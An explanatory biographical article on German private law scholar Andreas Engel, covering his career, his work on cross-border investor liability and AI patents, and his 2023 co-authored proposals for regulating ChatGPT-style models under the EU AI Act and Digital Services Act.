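# Andreas Engel: a German private law scholar and his work on AI regulation

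## Legal education, doctorate and academic posts

Andreas Engel (born 1984) is a German legal scholar who works on private law and the law of digital technology. He has held a fixed-term post at Heidelberg University since December 2020. People who follow AI regulation mostly know him for "Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models", which he wrote with Marco Mauer and Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). The paper appeared in 2023 in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. By August 2023 it had drawn more than 11,000 accesses, a count of clicks rather than readers, according to his publication list, Heidelberg University's *Schriftenverzeichnis Andreas Engel* (2023). He is also one of the four editors of the *Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative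 AI* (2025). He published nothing on AI before 2020, twelve years after his first article.

### The legal fields and the German qualifications

Private law covers contracts, property and liability for harm between private persons and companies. When such a dispute crosses a border, private international law determines which country's courts hear it and which country's law they apply. Despite the name, most of its rules are national or EU law. *International Capital Market Tort Law in the USA and the EU* (2020), a notice from the Max Planck Institute for Private Law about Engel's doctoral thesis, gives the example of investors who lose money because a company published false information. If the company's securities trade in more than one country, a court must determine which country's law decides whether the company has to pay them.

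Comparative law is the study of how different legal systems deal with the same problem, and it does not by itself settle any case. Engel's thesis was partly a work of comparative law, since he compared how the United States and the EU choose which law applies.

To qualify, German lawyers sit a first examination at the end of their university studies and a second state examination after about two years of practical training with courts, public authorities and law firms. Only someone who has passed both can become a judge or, by the normal route, an attorney. A doctorate is optional. Those who want a professorship traditionally add a habilitation, a second large piece of research that is usually another book. A faculty examines this work before certifying the candidate to teach particular subjects.

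Christian Heinze, the professor for whom Engel has worked since 2019, took about 13 years to get from the first examination to his first chair. According to his CV, the University of Cologne's *Lebenslauf von Christian Heinze* (2025), he passed the first examination in 2001 and the second in 2005, took his doctorate in 2007 and completed his habilitation in 2014. The habilitation covered seven fields, from civil law to comparative law, and he took up the chair, in Hanover, the same year.

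### Munich, Oxford, Hamburg and Yale

Heidelberg University's staff page *Dr. Andreas Engel, LL.M. (Yale), Senior Research Fellow*, last changed on 7 May 2025, has the fullest chronology of Engel's career. He studied law at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich from 2004 to 2006 and spent the next academic year at New College, Oxford, where he earned a Diploma in Legal Studies. He then returned to Munich until 2010, when he passed the first examination. Several bodies gave him scholarships, including the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes (the German Academic Scholarship Foundation) and the Maximilianeum Foundation, which supports gifted students in Bavaria. In 2008, while he was still a student, a German tax law journal published his article on the notarisation of company documents abroad.

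In 2010 he moved to Hamburg and became a research assistant to Jürgen Basedow at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, a research institute outside the university system. He also began his practical training under the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court that year. Heidelberg University lists the training as lasting from 2010 to 2013 and his time at the institute from 2010 to 2017, "with interruptions for studies and placements abroad".

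During his training, he worked in two civil chambers of the regional court. One dealt with unfair commercial practices, and the other with private international law and patent law, both of which appear in his later research. He also spent time at Goldman Sachs Bank in Zurich and at the Federal Ministry of Finance. In 2012 he attended the summer course in private international law at the Hague Academy of International Law, and he later co-wrote a report on it for a journal of European private law. He passed the second state examination in Hamburg in 2013.

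Engel then studied at Yale in 2014 and 2015 for the LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, which he received in 2015. He passed the New York bar examination the same year. Heidelberg lists only the examination, and he does not claim admission to practise in New York, which is a separate step. In the preface to his published thesis, *Internationales Kapitalmarktdeliktsrecht* (2019), Engel thanks five Yale professors, including Ian Ayres, Harold Koh and Roberta Romano, for introducing him to American law and the economic analysis of law.

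The University of Hamburg's law faculty accepted the thesis on 25 April 2018. Basedow had suggested the topic and supervised the work, and Reinhard Ellger wrote the second report. The book came out in 2019 in the Max Planck Institute's own series. In it, Engel thanks many people for comments on the manuscript, including Philipp Hacker, so the two were in contact at least four years before their ChatGPT paper. Engel also thanks Heinze as an important adviser.

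### Karlsruhe, Hanover and Heidelberg

By the time the faculty accepted the thesis, Engel had left the institute. From 2017 to 2019 he clerked for Justice Peter M. Huber at the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, where clerks are qualified lawyers who help the justices prepare their decisions. Engel already had a connection to Huber, whom he names in the 2019 preface as chairman of the trustees of the Maximilianeum Foundation, which had supported Engel since the start of his studies. Some of his publications reflect his time at the court, most clearly a 2022 chapter on how it has treated the immunity of foreign states.

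In 2019 Engel joined Heinze at the Institute for Legal Informatics of Leibniz University Hannover. In German usage, legal informatics includes information technology law. Heinze's chair covered civil law and intellectual property, with an emphasis on patents and trade marks. From 2002 to 2013 Heinze had worked at the same Max Planck Institute as Engel, where they overlapped for about three years. Basedow had examined Heinze's doctorate and habilitation. The move took Engel from an institute devoted to foreign and international private law to one devoted to technology. His first publications on AI, which concern patents, date from 2020.

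Heinze took a chair at Heidelberg in 2020, and Engel has worked there since that December. Much of his teaching has been in ordinary civil law. In the summer of 2024 and the following winter, he taught a tutorial preparing students for the civil law part of the state examination. In the summer of 2025, he gave the lecture on information technology law.

Engel held two short fellowships in 2025, in May at the European New School of Digital Studies, the part of Viadrina where Hacker has one of his two affiliations, and in June at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on the digital society. He has remained connected to the Weizenbaum Institute, whose profile *Dr. Andreas Engel* lists him as an "Associate Researcher" in a group on norm setting and decision processes, where his project is on liability law and cybersecurity. He also sits on the board of trustees of the German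 Foundation for Law and Computer Science, whose executive board Heinze has chaired since 2021.

### One post, several English titles

Engel's rank in both Hanover and Heidelberg is *Akademischer Rat auf Zeit* (often shortened to "a.Z."), literally "academic councillor for a limited time". It is a civil service grade below professor and has no exact English counterpart.

A post of the same kind that Heinze advertised at the University of Cologne in 2025 shows what the rank involves. The position of *Akademischer Rat / Akademische Rätin auf Zeit (w/m/d)* was full-time for three years on pay grade A13. The holder teaches four hours a week during the semester, contributes to the chair's research and pursues independent research "mit dem Ziel der wissenschaftlichen Qualifizierung" (towards a further academic qualification), which in law normally means a habilitation. Applicants needed above-average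 results in the state examinations, and an outstanding doctorate counted in their favour. Engel's terms at Heidelberg may differ in detail, because the two universities are in different federal states with their own rules on civil servants.

Heidelberg University has translated the rank in at least four ways. *Team*, a page of Heinze's chair last changed in August 2023, lists him as "Assistant". The staff page of May 2025 is headed "Senior Research Fellow" but further down gives the post as "Lecturer (Akademischer Rat a.Z.)". A newer page, *Dr. Andreas Engel, LL.M. (Yale)*, lists him as "Academic Councillor (non-permanent)".

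The different titles do not reflect a promotion, as the start date, the chair and the German rank stay the same. None of them makes Engel a professor. The last version is the clumsiest English and probably the most accurate. "Lecturer" is the most likely to mislead, because a lecturer at a British university often has a permanent job.

Heinze held the "Chair of Civil Law, Commercial Law, European Law and Comparative Law" named in Engel's entry, so the title does not mean that Engel was a professor of comparative law. Engel lists his research interests as civil law, the law of digitalisation (particularly AI, cybersecurity and data protection), intellectual property and private international law. He does not list comparative law, although his thesis was comparative.

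The newer staff pages also give much less detail than the old one. On the "Academic Councillor" page, Heidelberg University lists only his present post and the two fellowships of 2025 under his biography, omitting Hanover, the Constitutional Court and the Max Planck Institute. A second, undated version of Heidelberg University's *Dr. Andreas Engel, LL.M. (Yale)* includes the Hamburg court training of 2010 to 2013 but also omits those three employers. Its list of qualifications stops at 2015 and does not include the Hamburg doctorate, although its heading calls him "Dr.".

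The omissions from the newer Heidelberg page look like careless cuts in a website redesign rather than corrections, since other records support all the missing details. The author's note in Engel's printed thesis lists the doctorate and all three employers. In January 2020, the Max Planck Institute for Private Law described him as a former research assistant who was then with Heinze in Hanover. The Weizenbaum Institute mentions the clerkship. The older Heidelberg page is the better source for his CV, except for the fellowships, which are on the newer page.

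### Position in late 2026

Heinze left Heidelberg for a chair at Cologne in 2025. An advertisement for a post there at Engel's rank, with a deadline of 15 November 2025, names Heinze as head of the chair. Engel had followed Heinze from Hanover to Heidelberg five years earlier, but there is no sign that he applied for the Cologne post or took it. His Heidelberg entry still links him to Heinze, so his current position is somewhat unclear.

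Engel appears to be at Heidelberg. The Weizenbaum Institute still described him as a Senior Research Fellow there in July 2026, although institutes often leave old biographies online for years.

He has also been teaching at Viadrina. The European New School of Digital Studies' *news & events* for 2026 lists him as the instructor of a seminar at Hacker's chair. Students prepare for a conference on the "human-AI economy" at the Hasso Plattner Institute, attend it and discuss it afterwards. The school gives no title or employer for him. German universities regularly bring in outside lecturers for single seminars, so the listing does not show that he has moved to Viadrina.

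If Heidelberg appoints for three years at a time, as Cologne does, two terms starting in December 2020 would have run until the end of November 2026. Heidelberg has not published an end date for Engel's post, and an extension is possible.

Engel is very probably working on a habilitation. On 28 April 2025 he spoke on "Cybersicherheit durch Haftungsrecht" (cybersecurity through liability law) at the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg. Heidelberg University's *Dr. Andreas Engel, LL.M. (Yale) Presentations (Selection)* gives the occasion as the *Habilitand\*innenkolloquium*, the institute's colloquium for people writing a habilitation. He had not published a habilitation thesis by 29 July 2025, when his doctoral thesis was the only monograph on his publication list, Heidelberg University's *Veröffentlichungen* (2025). This is weak evidence against a finished manuscript, because a habilitation thesis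 often appears in print well after the faculty has accepted it.

A search in December 2026, eight years after Engel's doctorate, found no completed habilitation, professorship or other new post. The gap is unremarkable, since Heinze took seven years to get from his doctorate to his habilitation.

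## Research on cross-border liability and on patents for AI inventions

Engel spent several years on his doctoral thesis, which covers the law that governs investors' claims over false company information. Heidelberg University lists talks he gave on the subject in Hamburg in 2014 and in Mannheim in 2016. The published book is 371 pages long.

### False information on capital markets

Engel opens with Volkswagen, which had fitted diesel cars with devices that manipulated emissions during tests. Investors claimed that the company had disclosed the financial risks too late. Their chances depend partly on which country's law applies. An investor normally has to prove that the false information affected the decision to buy. American courts make this easier with the "fraud-on-the-market" theory. They presume that a share's price reflects all public information, including false information, so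 anyone who buys at that price has relied on it. Germany's highest civil court has required ordinary proof of causation, at least for claims under the general provision on intentional harm.

American and European courts also determine the governing law differently. American courts ask how far American law reaches. They used to look for conduct or effects in the United States, until the Supreme Court replaced those tests in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Since then, private investors have been able to rely on American securities law only if the security was listed on an American exchange or bought in the United States. European courts ask which country's law, their own or a foreign one, fits the case. They use the Rome II Regulation, which contains the EU's rules on the law governing liability outside contract. Under the general rule in Article 4, they apply the law of the country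 where the damage occurs. That place is harder to determine for a fall in the value of shares than for a physical injury.

For example, a Dutch company whose shares trade only in Frankfurt, where it has a duty to keep the market informed, might hide a large loss. An investor in Vienna buys shares on the Frankfurt exchange, pays from a Viennese bank account and loses money when the company's loss is revealed. American law does not apply, since neither the listing nor the purchase is American. A European court could place the damage in Vienna, where the money left the account, or in Frankfurt, where the investor paid too much for the shares.

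Engel worked through these candidates, along with the company's seat and the investor's home, using EU Court of Justice rulings on the related question of which courts may hear such a case. In *Kolassa* (2015), the Court gave weight to the investor's bank account. A year later, in *Universal Music*, it held that an account alone was not enough, and in *Löber* (2018) it considered the account together with other circumstances. Engel concluded that these rulings had not satisfactorily settled which law applies. The uncertainty also hinders collective claims. If each investor's bank account determined the law, a single case could involve the laws of ten countries, which Engel thought hardly practicable.

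In the last chapter, he considers a uniform law for all countries and a right for companies to choose the governing law, then drafts his own rule. According to a 2020 summary by the Max Planck Institute for Private Law, the rule would let investors choose among the laws of all the states in which there was a duty to disclose the information. Engel thought this would fix the defects without fundamentally changing the existing system, and he also wanted measures in the liability law itself to protect investors.

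In the example, only German law would qualify, wherever the investors live. If the company also listed its shares in New York and took on disclosure duties there, the Viennese investor could choose American law, even for shares bought in Frankfurt. The fraud-on-the-market presumption might then apply, because under Article 22 of Rome II the governing law also supplies legal presumptions. Choosing American law would not make the American class action available, because that is a matter of court procedure.

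Companies would gain some predictability, since they know where they owe disclosure but not where every buyer keeps a bank account. However, a company listed in several countries would have to account for the strictest of their laws. The proposal also requires an application or consent, presumably to protect companies whose shares others have started trading without their involvement. Engel also discusses the objections that tying liability to disclosure duties is a form of protectionism and makes the law too complex.

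The Court of Justice later took a similar approach to jurisdiction. In *Vereniging van Effectenbezitters v BP* (2021), it held that investment accounts in the Netherlands did not give Dutch courts jurisdiction over BP, which had no statutory reporting duties there. But the ruling does not address the governing law, and it does not let investors choose it.

Thomale reviewed the book in the journal *RdW* in 2020, according to Engel's publication list at Heidelberg University.

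### The Rome II commentary and the *Gtflix Tv* note

Engel has also written the commentary on Articles 15 to 32 of Rome II in the *juris PraxisKommentar BGB*, a large reference work on German civil law. German judges and lawyers rely on such commentaries, which explain the case law and disputes about each article of a piece of legislation. Engel's part appeared in the 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2023 editions, so he took it on before finishing his doctorate.

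Engel's articles mostly concern what a court does after it has chosen the governing law under the regulation's earlier rules. Under Article 15, the chosen law determines who is liable, what defences there are, how much the victim receives and when the claim expires. Article 16 allows the court to apply certain mandatory rules of its own country whatever the chosen law. Under Article 26, it can refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with its own public policy. The last few articles deal with treaties, review and dates.

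Article 17 has the closest link to the thesis. It requires courts to take account, where appropriate, of the safety and conduct rules in force where the harmful act took place. If two German residents collide on an English road, German law may govern the claim, but the court still has to consider the English rule of driving on the left. Engel examines whether the article can also cover disclosure duties when one country's law governs an investor's claim and another's determines what the company had to publish.

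His case notes are mostly about jurisdiction, and several concern statements on the internet. The best known of these cases is *Gtflix Tv* (C-251/20), in which a Czech adult film company sued a director living in Hungary over disparaging comments he had posted. It sued in France for both damages and the removal of the comments.

Under the Court of Justice's earlier rulings, the victim of such comments could claim the whole loss in the defendant's home country or in the country where the victim's interests were centred. The victim could also sue in each country where people could read the comments, but only for the damage suffered there. Lawyers call this the mosaic approach, since each court deals with one piece of the loss. It lets victims go to a nearby court, but it exposes the defendant to lawsuits in many countries at once, and dividing the damage to a reputation by country is rather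 artificial.

On 21 December 2021, the Court kept the mosaic approach. Gtflix Tv could claim damages in France for the harm it had suffered there, even though the French courts could not order the comments' removal. Engel published a two-page note on the judgment in the European business law journal *EuZW*. His publication list describes the subject as the "so-called mosaic solution" but does not give his opinion of it. He had already cited *Shevill*, the 1995 ruling in which the Court introduced the approach, in the part of his thesis that justifies the investor's choice of law.

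### Who can be the inventor

In Germany, the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or to someone who acquired it from the inventor, and the application must name the inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American, challenged this arrangement by applying for patents in several countries and naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. One of the applications was for a food container with a fractal wall.

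The European Patent Office refused two of Thaler's applications on 27 January 2020. According to EPLAW, an association of European patent lawyers, the office held that only natural persons could be inventors. The office also rejected his argument that he had acquired the rights as the owner of DABUS, reasoning that a machine has no rights to transfer.

Engel responded to this decision and to similar ones in Britain and the United States in *Can a Patent Be Granted for an AI-Generated Invention?*, a short article in the "Opinion" section of GRUR International (2020). According to its abstract, the three offices reached the same result in different ways. The European office concentrated on formal rules and the American one on the wording of the statute, while the British office went further into the substance. Engel found support for the refusals in the lack of a clear consensus that AI should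 count as an inventor, and in the difficult questions that would follow if it did.

He did not think the decisions ruled out patents for inventions made with the help of AI. Where AI has merely facilitated the work, the applicant can still name a human inventor. If society wants patents for inventions generated by the AI itself, Engel suggested, one possible solution is to give ownership directly to the company that operates or owns the AI. This would avoid the problem that had defeated Thaler, since the machine would not have to transfer anything.

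In the same year, Heinze and Engel (2020) wrote *KI und Patentrecht*, a 57-page chapter on AI and patent law in a handbook on AI and robotics. They took the view that only a natural person can be an inventor. The Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) ruling cites the chapter in a list of 17 works supporting this view and cites three for the opposing view. The citation shows that Heinze and Engel held the majority opinion, but it is not evidence that they influenced the judges.

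### How the DABUS cases ended

The European appeal failed on 21 December 2021. In the European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the board concluded that "a machine is not an inventor" under the European Patent Convention. According to the office's *Press Communiqué on decisions J 8/20 and J 9/20*, the board also refused Thaler's fallback request, in which he named no inventor and merely claimed the right to the patent for himself.

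Thaler did slightly better in Germany, where he made four requests in order of preference and won on the last. The Federal Patent Court ruled on them in 2021, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the result on 11 June 2024 for partly different reasons.

| Thaler's request | Successful? | Reason given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Name DABUS as inventor, care of Thaler | No | Only a natural person can be an inventor |
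| Name no inventor | No | The application must name one, even if AI helped to find the invention |
| Name Thaler, and state in the description that DABUS created the invention | No | The statement leaves it unclear who the inventor is |
| Name Thaler, adding that he prompted DABUS to generate the invention | Yes | Thaler is clearly the inventor and DABUS his tool |

In *FOOD CONTAINER* (2021), the lower court, the Bundespatentgericht, relied on the idea of "inventor's honour". The law requires applicants to name the inventor partly to give that person recognition, which means nothing to a machine. Thaler had complained that he had to name the inventor truthfully but would lose the application if he did. The judges replied that the duty of truthfulness covers facts, whereas his belief that DABUS was the inventor was a legal opinion.

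The Federal Court of Justice put more weight on the human contribution. A person counts as the inventor if they significantly influenced the overall result, even if their contribution was not itself inventive. The court left open whether owning or building the system is enough, or whether the person has to do something closer to the invention, such as training the system for the task or selecting among its results. It added that, according to scientific knowledge at the time, no system searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence.

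This fits Engel's view that a human can still be identified as the inventor of AI-assisted work. It also leaves little need for his proposal to assign ownerless AI inventions to a company, since there are none if someone has always contributed enough to be the inventor. The court also held that the rights to an invention arise in natural persons and never originally in an organisation, so Engel's proposal would need new legislation. He had made it only for the case where patents on such inventions were desirable.

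### Whether AI raises the bar for a patent

To be patented, an invention must be new and involve an inventive step, meaning that it would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field who knew the existing technology. In June 2022, Engel published an article on the inventive step requirement in GRUR, a leading German journal of intellectual property law. Its main title translates as "Inventive Step and Artificial Intelligence", and according to its subtitle, it is about how the growing use of AI affects the way lawyers understand the requirement.

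For example, if chemistry laboratories routinely use AI to search millions of compounds, a compound that such a search would find may be obvious to a skilled person with the usual tools, even if no chemist would have thought of it unaided. On this reasoning, patents become harder to get for everyone, including inventors who do not use AI. The counter-argument is that a machine can find a compound by searching everything, even if existing knowledge did not point to it. Patent examiners would also have to establish which AI tools were normal in a field on the day of the application. Engel's title identifies the problem but does not indicate which side he took.

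The German DABUS rulings touch on the question but do not resolve it. The Federal Patent Court stated that courts judge inventive step objectively, so it makes no difference whether an invention came from systematic work, a lucky accident or AI. That statement concerns the tools the actual inventor used, whereas Engel's title is about the effect of widespread AI use, which depends on the tools the hypothetical skilled person would have. The Federal Court of Justice expressly left open whether, and under what conditions, the use of AI could rule out an inventive step, because it could decide who the inventor was without answering that.

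## The work with Philipp Hacker on regulating ChatGPT

Hacker's chair at the European New School of Digital Studies covers the law and ethics of digital society. Like Engel, he has an LL.M. from Yale. After the thanks in Engel's 2019 preface, the next trace of contact between them is an online talk on AI and patent law that Engel gave at the school's research seminar on 30 November 2021, listed in his *Presentations (Selection)*. They do not explain in their joint texts how they came to write together.

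OpenAI released ChatGPT exactly a year after that talk. On 20 January 2023, Hacker, Engel and Theresa List published *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* on Verfassungsblog, a blog about public law. They used ChatGPT to write parts of the technical introduction, and they put its text in italics and the prompts in footnotes.

Sixteen days later, on 5 February, Hacker uploaded the first version of the paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), to the preprint server arXiv. List was no longer an author, and Marco Mauer, a student assistant at Hacker's school, had joined. In March, Hacker, Engel and Mauer summarised the paper on the Oxford Business Law Blog, and by 12 May they had revised it seven times. On 19 May, Hacker, Engel and Amelie Berz commented on the latest draft of the EU's AI law for the news site Tech Monitor.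 The paper appeared at FAccT in June.

Hacker, Engel and Berz also wrote a German-language article on data protection, hate speech and disinformation for ZUM, a journal of copyright and media law. Heidelberg University describes it as partly an updated translation of a section of the conference paper. Most of the 2023 texts make the same argument at different lengths, so they add less to Engel's work than one might expect from their number.

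### The problem with the Council's draft

The argument is mainly about the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and legislators adopted in 2024. Its heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. This works well for a program that only sorts job applications. ChatGPT can do this too, but people mostly use it for other things.

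The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, began to address general-purpose AI systems in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Under the draft AI Act they agreed on 6 December 2022, a general-purpose system would in principle have to meet the high-risk requirements if anyone might use it for a high-risk purpose. Engel and his co-authors pointed out on Verfassungsblog that almost every large model would meet that test. A model that writes fluent text can also rank job candidates or draft letters to hospital patients.

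The developer would then have to identify the foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights from each of these uses and plan how to reduce them, without knowing who would use the model or how. Engel and his co-authors thought this was nearly impossible. Much of the work would also be wasted, because many of the uses would never happen.

The draft offered two ways to avoid or reduce the requirements. A developer could exclude all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith, but the authors expected this exception to fail in most cases. The Council also left it to the Commission to adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems in later legislation. The Commission could have made them much lighter, so the bad outcome the authors described was possible under the draft but not certain.

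They expected small and non-commercial developers to suffer most. In *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, Hacker (2023) quoted long passages of the revised paper to the German parliament's digital affairs committee, including one on Stable Diffusion, an image generator from a research project at LMU Munich. The AI Act exempts research, but the authors thought the exemption would probably end once a developer released its model to the public. Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford to comply and many open-source developers could not, so fewer companies might end up controlling the market.

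The authors wanted the high-risk duties to fall on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose. A company that screens résumés with a language model, for example, would have to manage the risks of that screening. They compared this to product safety law, which requires screws to meet aviation standards only if they go into aircraft.

The analogy is imperfect because an aircraft manufacturer can test a screw before fitting it, whereas a company that rents access to a language model usually cannot inspect the training data and may be unable to correct a fault it finds. Engel and his co-authors recognised this problem, and their full proposal gives developers more duties than the analogy suggests.

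### Developers, deployers, users and recipients

Engel and his co-authors called the models "large generative AI models", or LGAIMs, and defined several roles for the people and companies involved. In one of their examples, adidas uses Stable Diffusion to create a design. In another, a parent uses ChatGPT for a birthday invitation. The table shows the roles in both examples and the closest terms in the final AI Act.

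| Role in the paper | Activity | Example | Closest term in the final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | The makers of Stable Diffusion | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Deployer | Adapts the model to a particular use | A company that fine-tunes it for sportswear design | Provider of an AI system |
| Professional user | Generates output for work | adidas | Deployer |
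| Non-professional user | Generates output privately | The parent | None, since private users have no duties |
| Recipient | Sees or buys the result | adidas customers, party guests | Affected person |

One company can have several roles. If adidas fine-tuned the model itself, it would be both deployer and professional user. "Deployer" is easy to misread today because in the final AI Act it means roughly what the paper calls a professional user.

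Legislators did not adopt the term LGAIM. By May 2023, Hacker was content with "foundation model", which computer scientists already used, and wanted lawmakers to abandon "general-purpose AI system" because he found it too vague. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected that "foundation" made the models sound like a scientific advance whose wide adoption was inevitable. Legislators settled on "general-purpose AI model", according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

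### The four proposals

The first proposal was transparency. Developers and deployers would report where the training data came from, how well the model performed and what problems with harmful content had arisen. Ideally, they would also disclose the model's greenhouse gas emissions. Professional users would have to say which parts of their published content came from a model, so adidas would have to tell customers about its AI-generated design. Private users, such as parents making birthday invitations, would not. Engel and his co-authors admitted that this information might be of little use to someone buying clothes, but they considered it crucial in journalism, research and education, where readers could then check the facts.

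*The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) argues that telling people they are talking to a machine does not help them separate true answers from invented ones. The objection has less force against Hacker and Engel's version of disclosure, which also covers data and performance, but a reader of an AI-written article would still have to find the errors.

The second proposal was to tie risk management to the actual use, as in the résumé example. The company screening résumés would then need information that only the developer has, so the authors wanted to compel developers to cooperate with the deployers and users they had authorised. Since these companies might also compete with the developers, the authors borrowed safeguards from American pre-trial discovery, the procedure by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. A court could order the recipient to keep the information secret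 or exempt certain trade secrets from disclosure.

Engel and Hacker took their proposed rules on responsibility from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Companies could divide the duties among themselves by contract, but an injured person could claim the full damages from any of them. The company that paid could then recover money from the others. Developers and deployers would not be liable for matters beyond their influence.

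The third proposal, on non-discrimination, was an exception to the focus on use. The authors argued that discriminatory output was undesirable in every use, "even on birthday cards". They wanted developers to check training data for misrepresentation of protected groups, and expected more effort from larger companies. They suggested, for example, copying texts about nurses and doctors and swapping the genders.

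Balanced data does not guarantee fair decisions, however. A model might describe male and female nurses equally well and still rank one group lower in a particular hospital's hiring process. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) does not prescribe particular fairness outcomes for general-purpose AI because the context of use is unknown. It recommends disclosure and testing so that others can act once they know the context. This approach is closer to what Engel and his co-authors say about risk management than to the exception they make for discrimination.

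### Why the Digital Services Act missed ChatGPT

The fourth proposal concerned harmful content. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online intermediaries deal with illegal and harmful material. Facebook, for example, must let users report illegal posts, and it must review those reports and remove what is illegal. It must prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with officially recognised expertise.

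Engel and his co-authors thought that the DSA did not cover ChatGPT because it applies only to intermediaries, namely internet access providers, caching services and hosting services. ChatGPT most resembles a hosting service, but a host stores information that its users provide. A ChatGPT user provides only the prompt, and the model produces the answer. If the user then posts the answer on a social network, the DSA applies to the post. They thought that regulation at this stage often came too late, and the DSA generally does not cover closed groups on WhatsApp or Telegram.

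Engel and his co-authors wanted to extend parts of the DSA to the developers and deployers of these models. Trusted flaggers would try different prompts and report the ones that produced harmful output. Engineers would then have to change the model or block the output, and the largest models would undergo full audits. This is harder than moderating a social network, because a platform can delete a post, but a model may produce the same text again from a slightly different prompt. They also wanted engineers to look for obvious workarounds, but did not expect any technical filter to catch everything.

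In their Oxford summary, Hacker and colleagues suggested more broadly that laws about particular technologies become outdated quickly, since ChatGPT had overtaken the DSA immediately after its adoption and the AI Act even before it was adopted. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, likewise write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Even so, most of Hacker and colleagues' own proposals were rules for one technology.

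### Whether to regulate the model itself

In May 2023, committees of the European Parliament approved a different approach. Developers of all foundation models would have to work with independent experts to assess and reduce foreseeable dangers to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The authors responded in the version they revised for FAccT.

The April 2023 version is built around the four proposals. The revised text that Hacker quoted in May keeps them but arranges the duties in three layers: minimum standards for all models, high-risk rules for high-risk uses, and rules on cooperation between the companies involved. The minimum standards include transparency, data governance, cybersecurity, sustainability and content moderation. According to the February abstract, regulators should focus on high-risk applications and "not the pre-trained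 model itself", although the abstract already contained some duties for developers. The revised text is clearer that every model needs some regulation. It also adds cybersecurity, which was not among the four strategies in the abstract.

The authors still rejected risk assessment for every model. In their view, Parliament's text treated all foundation models as high-risk in practice, and developers would again have to deal with hypothetical dangers. They also wanted to soften a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, so that a developer with 20 million images could list everything that might be protected without researching the legal status of each image.

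Others wanted more regulation of the model. In an April 2023 policy brief, AI Now argued that developers make the decisions about data and design, so a law that covers only the final application lets them profit from the model without being responsible for its flaws. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* supports minimum standards because many other systems build on a foundation model, but warns that applying the full set of duties to every developer could be too burdensome.

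The paper's point about competition was also open to challenge. It was right that regulation might exclude small developers, but small companies that use models had different interests. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, the developer Mistral AI complained about the burden of regulation. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, supported requirements for foundation models. Most small companies buy or adapt models rather than train them, so duties on developers can save them work.

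Misuse is a harder problem for the authors' approach. A company that screens résumés may comply with a duty to manage risks, but someone planning a disinformation campaign will not. The authors left such cases largely to content moderation, which still depends on the developer. Their argument is therefore stronger against the Council's draft, which required an analysis of every high-risk use, than against a general duty to look for serious dangers in the model.

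### The proposals and the final AI Act

The final Act combines the two approaches. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* describes tiered obligations for different actors. All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, with some exceptions for open-source models. The high-risk rules still depend on how the AI is used.

The Act comes closest to the paper on transparency. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories also keep the documentation for at least ten years and normally send it to companies further down the chain within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This resembles the cooperation the paper proposed, but without its system of court orders.

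The disclosure duties for users are narrower in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* than in the paper. The regulation gives chatbots as an example of systems with special transparency duties under Article 50. The same article requires professional users to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, so an AI-generated shoe design would normally need no label.

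The AI Act's rules on risk management match much of what the paper proposed for ordinary models, but not for the most powerful ones. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate those risks, as the European Commission explains. These duties apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

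The high-risk rules are closest to the paper's main idea. Most of them were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months so that technical standards would be ready first. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine their providers from August 2026.

Legislators did not adopt the non-discrimination proposal. The Act's rules on data quality and bias apply to high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models only have to document, where applicable, how they looked for bias in their data. The Act also does not create notice procedures or trusted flaggers for models.

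The gap in the DSA has narrowed in another way. A recital to the AI Act, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding, mentions that a chatbot can serve as an online search engine if it searches the web and combines the results into an answer. The Commission has also used the DSA to question companies about generative AI. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) cites its information requests to Bing and other very large platforms and search engines. Engel and Hacker had predicted that the DSA would reach models once companies built them into such services. Their objection still matters when a chatbot answers without searching, because it is then neither storing a user's content nor acting as a search engine.

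These similarities do not show that the paper influenced the Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the political agreement of December 2023 to the Commission, the Spanish Council presidency, Parliament's text and the structure of the Council's draft. Many people were also calling for documentation and minimum standards at the time.

In a statement the day after the agreement, Hacker (2023) called its minimum standards for foundation models "extremely toothless" because they amounted to little more than transparency and copyright rules. This criticism fits the revised paper's proposals, which also covered cybersecurity and content moderation. But Hacker wrote the statement alone, so it is not evidence of Engel's opinion. Engel gave his own account of the final rules in a 2024 article.

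### Citations and Engel's share

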